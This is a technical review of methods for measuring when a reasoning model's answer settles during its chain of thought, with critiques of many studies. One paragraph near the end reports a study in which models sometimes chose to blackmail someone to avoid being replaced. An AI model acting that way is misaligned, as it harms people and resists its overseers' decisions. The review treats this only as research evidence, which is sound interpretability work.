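Cutting after every sentence or token gives a curve with hundreds of noisy points. Comparing each point with the next produces many false alarms, because there are hundreds of comparisons and each difference is noisy. With 50 samples at each cut and a true share of 50%, the typical error in the difference is 10 percentage points.

Change-point detection combines data from neighbouring cuts. It divides the curve into segments, fits a line to each, and adds a boundary only if the better fit justifies the extra segment. If the share stays constant for 20 cuts on each side of a jump, each side has 1,000 samples, and the typical error in the size of the jump falls to about 2 points.

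Bigelow and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. They first had the model write a response, including its reasoning, with greedy decoding. At each token they also considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each option. Weighting the outcomes by their probabilities gave a distribution of final answers at every token, which they turned into a single curve:

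yₜ = d(o₀, oₜ)

Here o₀ is the distribution at the start, oₜ is the distribution at token t, and d is the ordinary distance between the two lists of probabilities. A Bayesian model then estimated how many change points the curve had and where they were. Bigelow and colleagues accepted that a curve had at least one change point if that was more than nine times as probable as having none.

In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The curve has one clear change point, at token 34.

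The share of questions with at least one change point ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. The share was between 27% and 43% for the four mathematics and question-answering tasks. In the last-letter task, many change points came at the final answer, because the resampled text included the answer as well as the reasoning.

The tokens at change points tended to be as probable as other tokens, or slightly more so. An experimenter who cuts only where the model was uncertain about the next token could therefore miss some change points.

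Measuring distance from the start can make the reasoning look converged when the answer is still changing. Suppose train, car and coach are equally likely at the start. If the model switched from always recommending the car to always recommending the train, yₜ would stay the same, because both distributions are 0.82 from the starting one. Measuring from the full-trace responses avoids this problem at the end of the curve, because the distance reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

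The method also detected false change points on flat curves, because the software rescales each curve and makes tiny fluctuations look like real changes. Bigelow and colleagues therefore tuned its noise setting by hand and added a little random noise. Analysing each response took about a million tokens, but they found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 samples as with 30, so fewer samples may be enough.

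Du and colleagues use a related method that fits a constant level to each segment. They set it to report a false change in 2% of simulated flat curves, and count a change as important only if they are at least 95% sure that it exceeds 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the setup had no effect, but a similar later sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

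The last change point is a good candidate for the convergence point if the segment after it is flat and within the noise floor. This condition is needed because the curve may keep drifting slowly after the last change point. Six cuts, as in the worked example, are too few for change-point analysis.

### The model's own answer or the correct one

Convergence can mean approaching the model's final answer or approaching the correct answer. These differ if, in the trip example, the car is the right choice but the model makes an arithmetic mistake late in its reasoning and recommends the train.

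| Cut | Most common forced answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | Train |
| 20% | Train |
| 40% | Car |
| 60% | Car |
| 80% | Train |
| 100% | Train |

This trace converges at 80% when measured against the model's own final answer. The correct answer first appears at 40% but doesn't last, so the trace never converges under a rule that requires the correct answer to last.

Published definitions differ in the same way. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) measures agreement with the model's final answer, using five forced answers every 30 tokens. Five samples are few, since even if all five match the final answer, the model could still give a different answer up to 45% of the time (95% confidence bound).

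*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) places commitment at a boundary between steps only if the forced answer is correct there and at every later boundary. In its experiment, the model could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but it lost that ability during the trace and gave the correct answer reliably only near the end. Using the first correct answer instead would have placed many commitments before any reasoning.

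*Drop the Act* (2026) requires only that a forced answer from some prefix be correct. It treats everything after that point as performative, meaning that the model kept writing when its answer was already available. Traces that never produce the correct answer get a performative share of zero, the same as traces that reach it in the last step, so failures should be reported separately from the average.

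If a rule requires the answer to last, using the model's own final answer or the correct answer as the reference gives the same convergence point whenever the model is right. When the model is wrong, only its own answer gives a convergence point, which matters for studying how models settle on mistakes. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the answer options of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, at five points in each trace. In 33.8% of the model's errors, its final wrong option already ranked first by the midpoint and stayed there. With the correct answer as the reference, these traces would look the same as traces that wavered until the end.

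*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* instead places commitment at the largest one-step rise in confidence. On the worked curve, the largest change is the fall of 0.19 between 20% and 40%, so this kind of rule would choose 40%, even though the responses change again at 60%. The study reports that confidence stayed high after the boundary in all its traces, so its results probably depend less on the choice of rule. When a curve changes gradually, the largest step may be little more than noise.

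Open-ended questions often have no single correct response, so the practical reference is the model's own full-trace responses. A human-written response would work less well, because differences in style and length could keep the embedding distance above the noise floor even if the advice were the same.

### Control prefixes

A longer prefix gives the model more reasoning about the question, but it also makes the input longer and more like a finished trace. Either of these could change the responses. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the real prefix with one of three controls that had the same number of tokens:

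- random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which keep only the length
- the start of a trace for another question, which keeps the length and the form of a reasoning trace
- the original tokens in random order, which keep the length and the vocabulary

The experiment covered three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Each reasoning trace was cut at every tenth of its length, and the probability of each answer letter was measured at each cut. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no reasoning to the full trace, as a range across the five models.

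| Prefix | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.2 to +30.8 | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 | −1.6 to +0.7 |
| A trace for another question | −5.7 to +3.0 | −18.4 to −6.2 |
| The model's own trace, shuffled | +0.3 to +9.3 | +4.7 to +10.8 |

Random tokens brought almost no gain, so length alone can't explain the effect of reasoning. But they are an extreme filler, because no real trace looks like them. Repeating a neutral sentence would be a milder test.

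Traces from other questions rule out a benefit from the general form of reasoning. But they lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 18 points, so they aren't neutral. This may be because the borrowed reasoning discusses options by letter and pulls the model toward one of them. Each borrowed trace had to be at least as long as the one it replaced, so long traces were overrepresented.

The shuffled traces show how much the words contribute without their order. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, they produced about a third of the gain that the real traces did. Key terms and mentions of the answer remain after shuffling, and the model can apparently use some of them. On GPQA Diamond, the same model gained almost nothing from shuffled traces, so most of its improvement there depended on word order.

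These results concern accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the same controls can be applied to an embedding curve. In an invented example, D falls from 0.22 to 0 with the real trace, but only to 0.15 with traces from other questions. About a third of the real trace's fall might then come from a change that any reasoning causes, such as shorter responses. The borrowed traces should come from similar questions, since reasoning about an unrelated topic could appear in the response and raise D.

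Ballon and colleagues also found a problem with the reference, the full trace. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose until 90% of the trace and then fell sharply at 100%, because the model tended to put its answer in a box instead of giving a bare letter. This happened with 27% of its full traces. In those cases on MMLU-Pro, the method recorded the answer as A 68% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Every point on a convergence curve is compared with the full trace, so a formatting fault there would distort the whole curve.

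### Traces that never finish

Some traces reach the token limit before the reasoning ends, so they have no final response to compare with. Oladri and colleagues ran their model on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It finished within the limit on 62.0% of them, with 90.3% accuracy on those and 6.6% on the rest. They call the finished traces "converged", but finishing is different from reaching a convergence point, because a model can change its answer just before finishing, and the forced answer in an unfinished trace may have stayed the same for thousands of tokens.

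In an earlier run on the same problems, only 56.5% of traces finished. Oladri and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling variability, but both runs used greedy decoding, which doesn't sample. Small numerical differences or a change in the setup are more likely causes. Greedy decoding may also have increased the number of unfinished traces. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek advises against it for these models because it can cause repetition.

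Leaving out unfinished traces would bias the results toward problems the model can solve. Forcing an answer at the length limit and treating it as final keeps these traces, but the convergence point then depends on that limit.

It is safer to report a range. Suppose 62 of 100 traces finish, and 50 of those have converged by 6,000 tokens. Of the 38 unfinished traces, 20 give the same forced answer from 6,000 tokens to the limit. These numbers are invented, except for the 62%. The share that has converged by 6,000 tokens is then between 50%, if none of the unfinished traces had converged, and 70%, if those 20 would have kept their answer. The experimenter should also read the unfinished traces, because a model stuck in a loop can produce a flat curve by repeating the same text.

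Unfinished traces are also a reason to report convergence points in tokens as well as in shares of length. An unfinished trace has no final length, and using the token limit instead would make the share arbitrary, since doubling the limit would halve it. Reporting the number of tokens before and after the convergence point also separates how much reasoning a model needed from how long it kept writing. If two traces both converge after 800 tokens, and one ends at 1,000 while the other continues to 4,000, their convergence points are 80% and 20%, even though the models needed the same amount of reasoning.

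## What published curves have found

Published figures for when a model's answer settles seem to contradict each other. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, find that answers to mathematics questions most often settle 80–90% of the way through the trace. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, reports that 54–64% of a model's reasoning comes after its answer has settled. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, call 61–93% of the steps in correct traces redundant. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that the answer changed on only 32% of questions.

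All four studies force answers from cut traces, but they count different things on different questions.

| Study | Models | Questions | Cuts | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | R1-distilled Qwen-32B, and four others with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Facts, mathematics, science | Every sentence | Last change before the final answer |
| *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* | Four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two effort settings | Multiple choice, numeric answers, search queries, choice of tool | Every sentence | Last change before the final answer |
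| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics, science, logic, code | Every 2,048 tokens | Last change before the final answer |
| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Mathematics, correct traces only | Every step, or 30 cuts in longer traces | First correct answer |

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and all of it comes from open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the others have at most 70 billion. None of the published curves comes from a setting close to a large proprietary model writing a page of advice.

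### The last change of answer

Liu and Wang plot the distribution of convergence points for each set of questions. The peak is near 0 for NaturalQuestions (factual questions), so the model usually gave its final answer before doing any reasoning. The peak is around 0.8 for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH-500, and near 0.9 for GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. The other four models showed similar patterns, and larger models tended to settle earlier.

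In their abstract, Liu and Wang report a lower figure, with models typically converging after 60% of the steps on mathematics. Both figures could be true, because a distribution that peaks at 0.8 can average near 0.6 if it has a long tail of early convergence points. Anyone comparing a new result with theirs should therefore use the whole distribution.

Their traces were also short, averaging 236 tokens on GSM8K, or perhaps ten sentences. If the model works out the result in the eighth sentence and uses only the last two to check and state it, the convergence point is 0.8.

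Lorup's traces were much longer, which leaves more room for reasoning after the answer has settled. The table shows the share of thinking tokens that came after that point. Each trace was limited to 32,768 tokens. The hard set contains competition mathematics and graduate-level questions. The broader set covers mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code.

| Question set | Mean length in tokens | All traces | Correct | Wrong | Stopped by the limit |
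|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1,276 problems) | 16,057 | 54% | 65% | 59% | 36% |
| Broader (2,275 problems) | 10,729 | 64% | 67% | 59% | 53% |

Across both sets, half the traces had settled within the first 36% of their length.

These figures don't mean that the second half of the reasoning is useless, because some questions settle very late. On the hard set, the share of correct answers kept rising with the number of tokens allowed:

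| Tokens allowed | Hard set | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 56.7% | 77.8% |
| 8,192 | 61.7% | 82.6% |
| 16,384 | 67.6% | 84.4% |
| 32,768 | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| About 80,000 | 75.7% | 85.7% |

Lorup also searched the traces for explicit statements of the answer, such as "the answer is" or a boxed result. Only 8–10% of the tokens came after the first statement of the final answer that was not followed by a different answer. Searching traces for stated answers will therefore find far less surplus reasoning than forcing the model to answer early.

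Training can shift the convergence point without changing accuracy much. Lorup trained the same model mainly on its own shortest correct traces, and the new version used about a third fewer tokens, with accuracy within one percentage point at the same limit. Its median convergence point moved from 36% to 56% of the trace. The share rose even though the average number of tokens before the answer settled fell from 5,137 to 4,538, because the part after that point shrank by half.

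### How the spacing of cuts and the averaging matter

Lorup considers the 2,048-token spacing conservative because an answer may have settled up to 2,048 tokens before the first cut that shows it. Traces shorter than 3,072 tokens have no cuts and count as settling at the end. But wide spacing can also make the measured convergence point too early, because an answer can change and change back between two cuts.

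Brief changes of answer are common. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* cut traces after every sentence and found 7 to 14 answer changes per trace on numeric questions. The study repeated its analysis with a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. For Qwen3-4B on numeric questions, this raised the share of reasoning after the last change from 43% to 52%.

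But the smoothing misses a correct answer that first appears in the last sentence or two, because that answer never lasts long enough to count. The smoothed trace then seems to have settled on an earlier answer. The unsmoothed figures are therefore safer to compare with, and the table gives their ranges across the six model settings.

| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per trace | Reasoning after the last change |
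|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 35–47% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 25–51% |
| Search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 16–65% |
| Choice of tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 24–53% |

The 32% figure for Qwen3-4B is an average over tasks with very different results. Without smoothing, the model changed its answer at least once on 81% of the numeric questions but only 2% of the tool choices, so a different mix of tasks could give an average almost anywhere between those two.

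The last column must exclude traces whose answer never changed, because Qwen3-4B kept the same tool throughout in 98% of traces, yet its figure for that task is only 41%. If those traces counted, nearly all the reasoning would come after the last change. If unchanged traces are treated as settled from the start, and all traces are assumed to be equally long, the share of Qwen3-4B's reasoning after the last change would be about 54% on numeric questions and 73% on multiple choice. Lorup includes unchanged traces, so its 54–64% should be compared with these adjusted figures.

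### The first correct answer

Zhai and colleagues look for the first correct forced answer, as *Drop the Act* does, even if later answers differ, and they call every step after it redundant. Suppose a ten-step trace gives the correct answer after step 1, wrong answers after steps 2 to 9, and the correct answer again after step 10. Their definition counts 90% of the trace as redundant, but the last-change rule counts none of it.

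The table covers the 1,880 of 2,520 sampled traces that ended in a correct answer. The first figure in each pair comes from forcing the model to answer from its own partial reasoning, and the second from giving the same partial reasoning to GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | GSM8K: own answers | GSM8K: GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500: own answers | MATH-500: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
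| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for the median trace. In one trace, about the domain of log x², the first step restated the problem and worked out the domain, and the model then wrote 85 more steps. But the definition doesn't include a test with an empty trace, so the first step counts as enough even if the model could have answered from the question alone.

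The gap between the two readers supports the same conclusion. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from its own style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the two readers had different tasks. GPT-4o-mini was told to use only the partial reasoning, whereas the original model could solve the problem in its own way. The lower figures may therefore be closer to what the text contains, and the higher ones to what the model can do after reading it.

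As a check, they varied the minimum step length for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and got about 76% each time. They describe this as within 0.3 points of the reported value, but the main result for that model and dataset is 69.0%, a discrepancy that also needs explaining.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus steps to training that rewards correct answers and ignores length. In their simplified model of reasoning, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They claim to prove that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, because further attempts can only help. But stopping after K successes always gives the answer and takes K/p attempts on average, or six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. The claim holds only if the model can't detect success, but the strategy in their proof depends on detecting it. Rewards that ignore length may still encourage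 long traces, since further checking can help when the model is uncertain of its answer, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Harder questions

MATH-500 problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, which allows a comparison within one kind of task. Zhai and colleagues found less redundancy at the hardest level than at the easiest for all four models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
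|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 92.5% | 82.6% |

The average number of steps needed rose much more sharply, from 1.0 to 30.5 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. These averages cover only problems that the model solved within 8,192 tokens, so they exclude the hard problems that needed the most reasoning. The true decline with difficulty is probably steeper.

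*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* adds three harder sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

| Question set | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Reasoning after the last change | The same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 32.9% |

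The study concludes that 32–67% of the reasoning on these questions comes after the answer last changes, but that range is based on smoothed figures. Without smoothing, the range is 16–50%, and on AIME the last change typically came near the end. The AIME sample may also be tiny, since 27.2% and 72.7% are almost exactly 3/11 and 8/11.

Two of the studies used GPQA Diamond and got very different results. In one, more than a third of answers never changed, while in Liu and Wang's, convergence points peak near 90% of the trace. The form of the answer may explain part of this difference. In the GPQA example that Liu and Wang print, the model has to supply a formula and sees no options. A formula is much harder to match by luck than a choice among four letters, where a random early guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

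### Settled answers can be wrong

On Humanity's Last Exam, the forced answer stayed the same throughout 39.2% of traces, but only 5.2% of final answers were correct. Even if every correct answer was among the unchanged ones, 34% of traces kept the same wrong answer from beginning to end.

Liu and Wang found something similar on NaturalQuestions, where their main model usually settled on an answer before reasoning but answered only 35% of the questions correctly. In Lorup's experiments, 59% of the reasoning in wrong traces came after the answer had settled, compared with 65–67% in correct ones. That difference is far too small to identify correct answers by how early they settle.

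### Embedding the responses

In *The Evolution of Thought*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2026) cut the trace after every sentence, insert the closing marker, sample 32 free-text responses from each cut, and compare the responses using embeddings. This is closer to the full procedure than Bigelow and colleagues' method, but the examples are AIME problems, each of which has one correct numerical answer.

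They describe the result as a path through the model's semantic space, but the embeddings come from a separate Qwen3 embedding model that receives only the responses, not the original model's reasoning or internal activations.

To turn the embeddings into a curve, they take four steps:

1. They reduce all the embeddings to a smaller number of coordinates that capture most of the variation.
2. At each cut k, they summarize the 32 responses by their mean μₖ and their covariance Σₖ, which describes how the responses spread around the mean.
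3. They pool the responses from the last few cuts to get a reference with mean μ∞ and covariance Σ∞.
4. They treat both sets as normal distributions, written N, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D(k) = KL( N(μₖ, Σₖ) ‖ N(μ∞, Σ∞) )

In their main example, a problem from AIME 2024 with a trace of about 200 sentences, D(k) varies widely at first, then falls to a low plateau. The plateau is above zero because the reference mixes responses from several cuts, while each point on the curve uses responses from only one.

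The height of such a curve depends heavily on how varied the final responses are. In one dimension, if both distributions have standard deviation σ and their means are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With invented numbers, a shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 50 if σ is 0.01, but only 2 if σ is 0.05. Two questions whose responses shift equally far can therefore have curves of very different heights, so only the shapes are comparable. A covariance estimated from 32 responses can also describe variation in at most 31 dimensions. Wei and colleagues add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. If they use more than 31 dimensions, the result depends partly on that constant.

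They also plot response length. In the same AIME problem, some responses from early cuts run to hundreds of sentences, while those from later cuts are short and nearly constant in length. Wei and colleagues call this compensation, and it is the same leak that Koh and colleagues measured.

The semantic curve is hard to interpret because embeddings can depend on length. Wei and colleagues place convergence at the first cut where both the length and the embeddings are stable, and they treat this agreement as evidence of a real transition. But the embeddings may have stabilized because the length did. Liu and Shu's replacement test could check this.

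One paper reports that 97.3% of the later points lie inside a 95% ellipse on a two-dimensional plot. If the ellipse was fitted to those same points, it would contain about 95% of them whether or not the reasoning had converged.

Wei and colleagues find that convergence usually coincides with the first appearance of the final answer in the reasoning. Lorup's finding that explicit statements come late concerns a different event, so the two results don't conflict. A model may write "so that gives 204" in the middle of a calculation, then check it for thousands of tokens before declaring 204 to be the answer.

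### Search queries

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* includes a measurement on text without a fixed set of answers, in which the model had to write a query for a search tool. The study compared queries using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings and treated two as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9. By this standard, Qwen3-4B's query never changed in 54% of traces.

That share is probably too high, because the study compares each query only with the next one. If each query has a similarity of 0.9 to the one before it, the similarity between the first and third can be as low as 0.62, and the study would count neither change.

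The study also stopped Qwen3-4B's traces at random points and compared the resulting queries with the final ones, which gives something close to an embedding-based convergence curve.

| Average share of reasoning removed | Mean similarity to the final query |
|---|---|
| 91% | 0.902 |
| 65% | 0.953 |
| 46% | 0.972 |
| 30% | 0.982 |
| 0% | 0.998 |

The average similarity already exceeds the 0.9 threshold with 91% of the reasoning removed, so the threshold misses most of the change visible in the averages. The curve rises to the end without a clear flat section. We can't tell whether the rise from 0.90 to 0.998 reflects better searches or small changes in wording, because we don't know how similar two queries with different aims would be. The traces averaged about 230 tokens and the queries were short, so longer responses such as advice or essays could give quite different results.

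## What a flat curve says about the model's computation

A flat convergence curve shows that responses from the later cuts mean much the same as responses from the full trace. The curve records responses, not what happened inside the model, so it can't establish what people often infer from it: that the model had already decided, that the rest of the reasoning did nothing, or that no computation happened while the meaning stayed the same. It also can't establish that the reasoning is faithful, even if it flattens late. Other experiments can test these claims.

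### "The model had already decided"

Lanham and colleagues inferred that the later sentences of a trace are probably post-hoc when forced answers match the final answer from early on, such as a tenth of the way through. But the request for an answer may itself cause the model to work one out at that point.

When an experimenter feeds a prefix back in, the model computes the same activations (its internal numbers at each token) for it as when it wrote the trace. But the closing marker and the request for an answer are new tokens, and the model runs through all its layers again for each of them. In doing so, it may combine information it hadn't combined before. In the invented trip example, sentence 4 completes the two totals, £120 and £110, and 97% of the answers forced after it recommend the car. The curve looks the same whether the model compared the totals while writing sentence 4 or only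 when the experimenter asked for an answer.

A probe avoids this problem because it reads the activations without asking the model anything. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted the final answer in three ways at the same positions in each trace:

- A probe received the activations up to that position.
- The model itself gave a forced answer, scored by the probabilities of the four answer letters.
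- Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the trace had committed to, or declined if it couldn't tell.

Boppana and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU exam questions, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well above chance from the start, long before the reader could. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was over 90% before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Goodfire, where most of the team works, adds in its summary post *Reasoning Theater* that "performative" doesn't imply deception.

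The table shows how much the slope of each method's accuracy differed from the slope of the reader's, averaged over the trace. A value near zero means that the method and the reader improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
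| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. The measure also misses a constant gap, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. Part of the gap may also exist because the reader could decline to answer, while the other two methods always had to choose.

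These results make an early decision more plausible on easy questions, but they don't prove one. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's eventual answer, so it could use anything in the activations that correlates with that answer, including features of the question. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a shortcut from a digit-counting task. The length of a trace depended mostly on how many digits the question contained, which the model had already read, so their probe could predict the length from the trace's first few tokens even if the model had no plan.

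Activations may also contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in reasoning traces and trained probes to predict whether the model would follow the error, correct it or ignore it. They then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. Across 11,556 generations, this failed to change the model's behaviour at any layer or strength they tried. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. A failed push doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, but changing the behaviour this way would be much stronger evidence of a decision than predicting it accurately with a probe.

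Probe accuracy also depends on the labels. When Jia and Mu replaced labels from a keyword rule with labels from a language-model judge, the same kind of probe on the same activations fell from 99.9% to 75.0% accuracy. The keyword labels had partly reflected which kind of error the experimenters had planted.

### When the answer only appears at the end

Xu and colleagues used a probe to look for early answers on 12 tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks. In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's probability for the final answer stayed at 49–52%, near chance, until the trace reached the last digit, then jumped to 94% or more. On commonsense questions, the probe detected some information about the answer within the first few tokens.

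Both the probe and the models' accuracy without reasoning, which was little better than chance, support the Parity result. But a model can make progress while the curve is flat. When it has counted all but one digit, it has nearly finished the task, but the last digit can still change the answer. A curve for the final answer therefore stays at 50% throughout the counting. A probe for the running count might have shown steady progress.

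Boppana et al. and Xu et al. agree that answers appear early on questions that mostly need recall and late on questions that need several steps. Xu et al. used one token's activations at a time, whereas Boppana et al.'s successful probe combined many tokens. Goodfire reports that the combined probe averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, while linear probes on single tokens reached at most 32%. Xu et al.'s probe was more flexible than a linear one, but it may still have missed early answers spread over several tokens.

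We also can't treat either the probe or the forced answer as the true record of what the model had concluded. On nearly all of Xu and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-32B's direct answers were better than the early probe's, so the probe missed something the model could work out when asked. In Boppana and colleagues' smaller distilled models, the probe became more accurate during the trace while forced answers hardly improved. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the forced answers, possibly because the model would never have written the forcing text itself.

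To test whether the model settled on its answer early, an experimenter could train one probe on its activations and another on the activations of a different model reading the same text. If both probes predict the answer equally well, the information is probably available from the text, and the first probe's success is weak evidence of what the first model had concluded. If only the first model's activations predict the answer, changing them should show whether the answer depends on them.

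### "The remaining reasoning did nothing"

By definition, the convergence point comes after the last change in the responses, so the text after it can't have changed them. This would be true even if that text contained a careful check.

In a hypothetical example, a model's first answer is right in 95 of 100 traces, and a check then corrects four of the five errors. The check changes nothing in the other 96 traces, so their curves are flat from the first answer onwards. Removing the check from all 100 traces would still lower accuracy from 99% to 95%. A check that only confirms an answer looks useless in that trace, but there was no way to tell beforehand which traces needed it.

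*Reasoning Theater* includes a trace in which later reasoning overturned a confident answer. The model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option reached 90% after the model had gone through all the choices, but at step 38 the model brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. Both the text and the probe then switched to another option.

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether a model backtracks or reconsiders only when it is uncertain. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe stayed at least 90% confident from beginning to end. These traces had 2.0 instances of backtracking or reconsidering per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. The abstract's claim that such instances occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in belief is therefore too strong, since the confident traces still had them at slightly less than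 half the rate of the others. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe shifted, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B tended to reconsider before the shift.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested the later text more directly. It calls the steps after the boundary (the point where confidence rises most) epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. The study changed a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

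| Numbers changed | Errors before the boundary, later text removed | Errors after the boundary, full trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text mattered less, but changing half its numbers still altered the answer 28% of the time. Some of those edits may have changed a statement of the answer itself, which the model then copied. The comparison also makes errors in the later text look less harmful, because the model could still use the intact derivation before them. When the errors came before the boundary, the study had removed everything that might have corrected them. A fairer comparison would let the model continue reasoning after either kind of error.

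According to the study, we shouldn't conclude that these steps have no use. They might adjust the model's confidence, help with a follow-up question or have served a purpose during training. The study also generated its forced answers with greedy decoding, which can miss large changes in an answer's probability.

Deleting a sentence can also be misleading because the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* therefore resamples until an idea stays out of the whole trace, and counts the attempts. It tested four models in a scenario where they sometimes chose to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and the models' choices barely changed without them. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more attempts to remove and had larger effects, whereas resampling only once had shown similar effects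 for every kind of sentence.

This method has its own bias. When an idea never returns in a trace, the model may have taken a different direction for other reasons, and that direction could also affect the choice. The result is therefore better evidence of which ideas matter than of exactly how much each one matters.

### Planting an error before a check

An experimenter can test whether a check does anything by inserting an error before it. In the trip example, the experimenter could change sentence 4 to say that fuel, parking and tolls come to £130, then let the model continue. If the model adds up the costs again and still recommends the car, its later reasoning can correct mistakes, even though there were none to correct in the unedited trace.

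Jia and Mu ran this kind of test on traces that had at least three steps and reached the correct answer. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. The edits included changed numbers and confident statements of a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B across 21,238 continuations. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

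| Questions | Usual accuracy | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected explicitly | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The two middle columns are much less reliable than the last. Among continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the judge counted between 4% and 89% as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. The wrong-answer rates didn't depend on those instructions, and two human annotators agreed on whether a continuation reached a wrong answer in all 500 cases they labelled.

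Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the written reasoning is decorative, because the model reaches the right answer despite a planted error. But the question is still in the model's input, so the model can redo the calculation in later steps and reach the right answer that way. Forcing an answer immediately after the error would distinguish the two explanations. If the forced answer is already right, the model didn't need the damaged step, but if the model is right only after it continues reasoning, the later steps corrected the error. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with inserted wrong answers fits the second explanation, because the model usually recovered only when it could continue reasoning.

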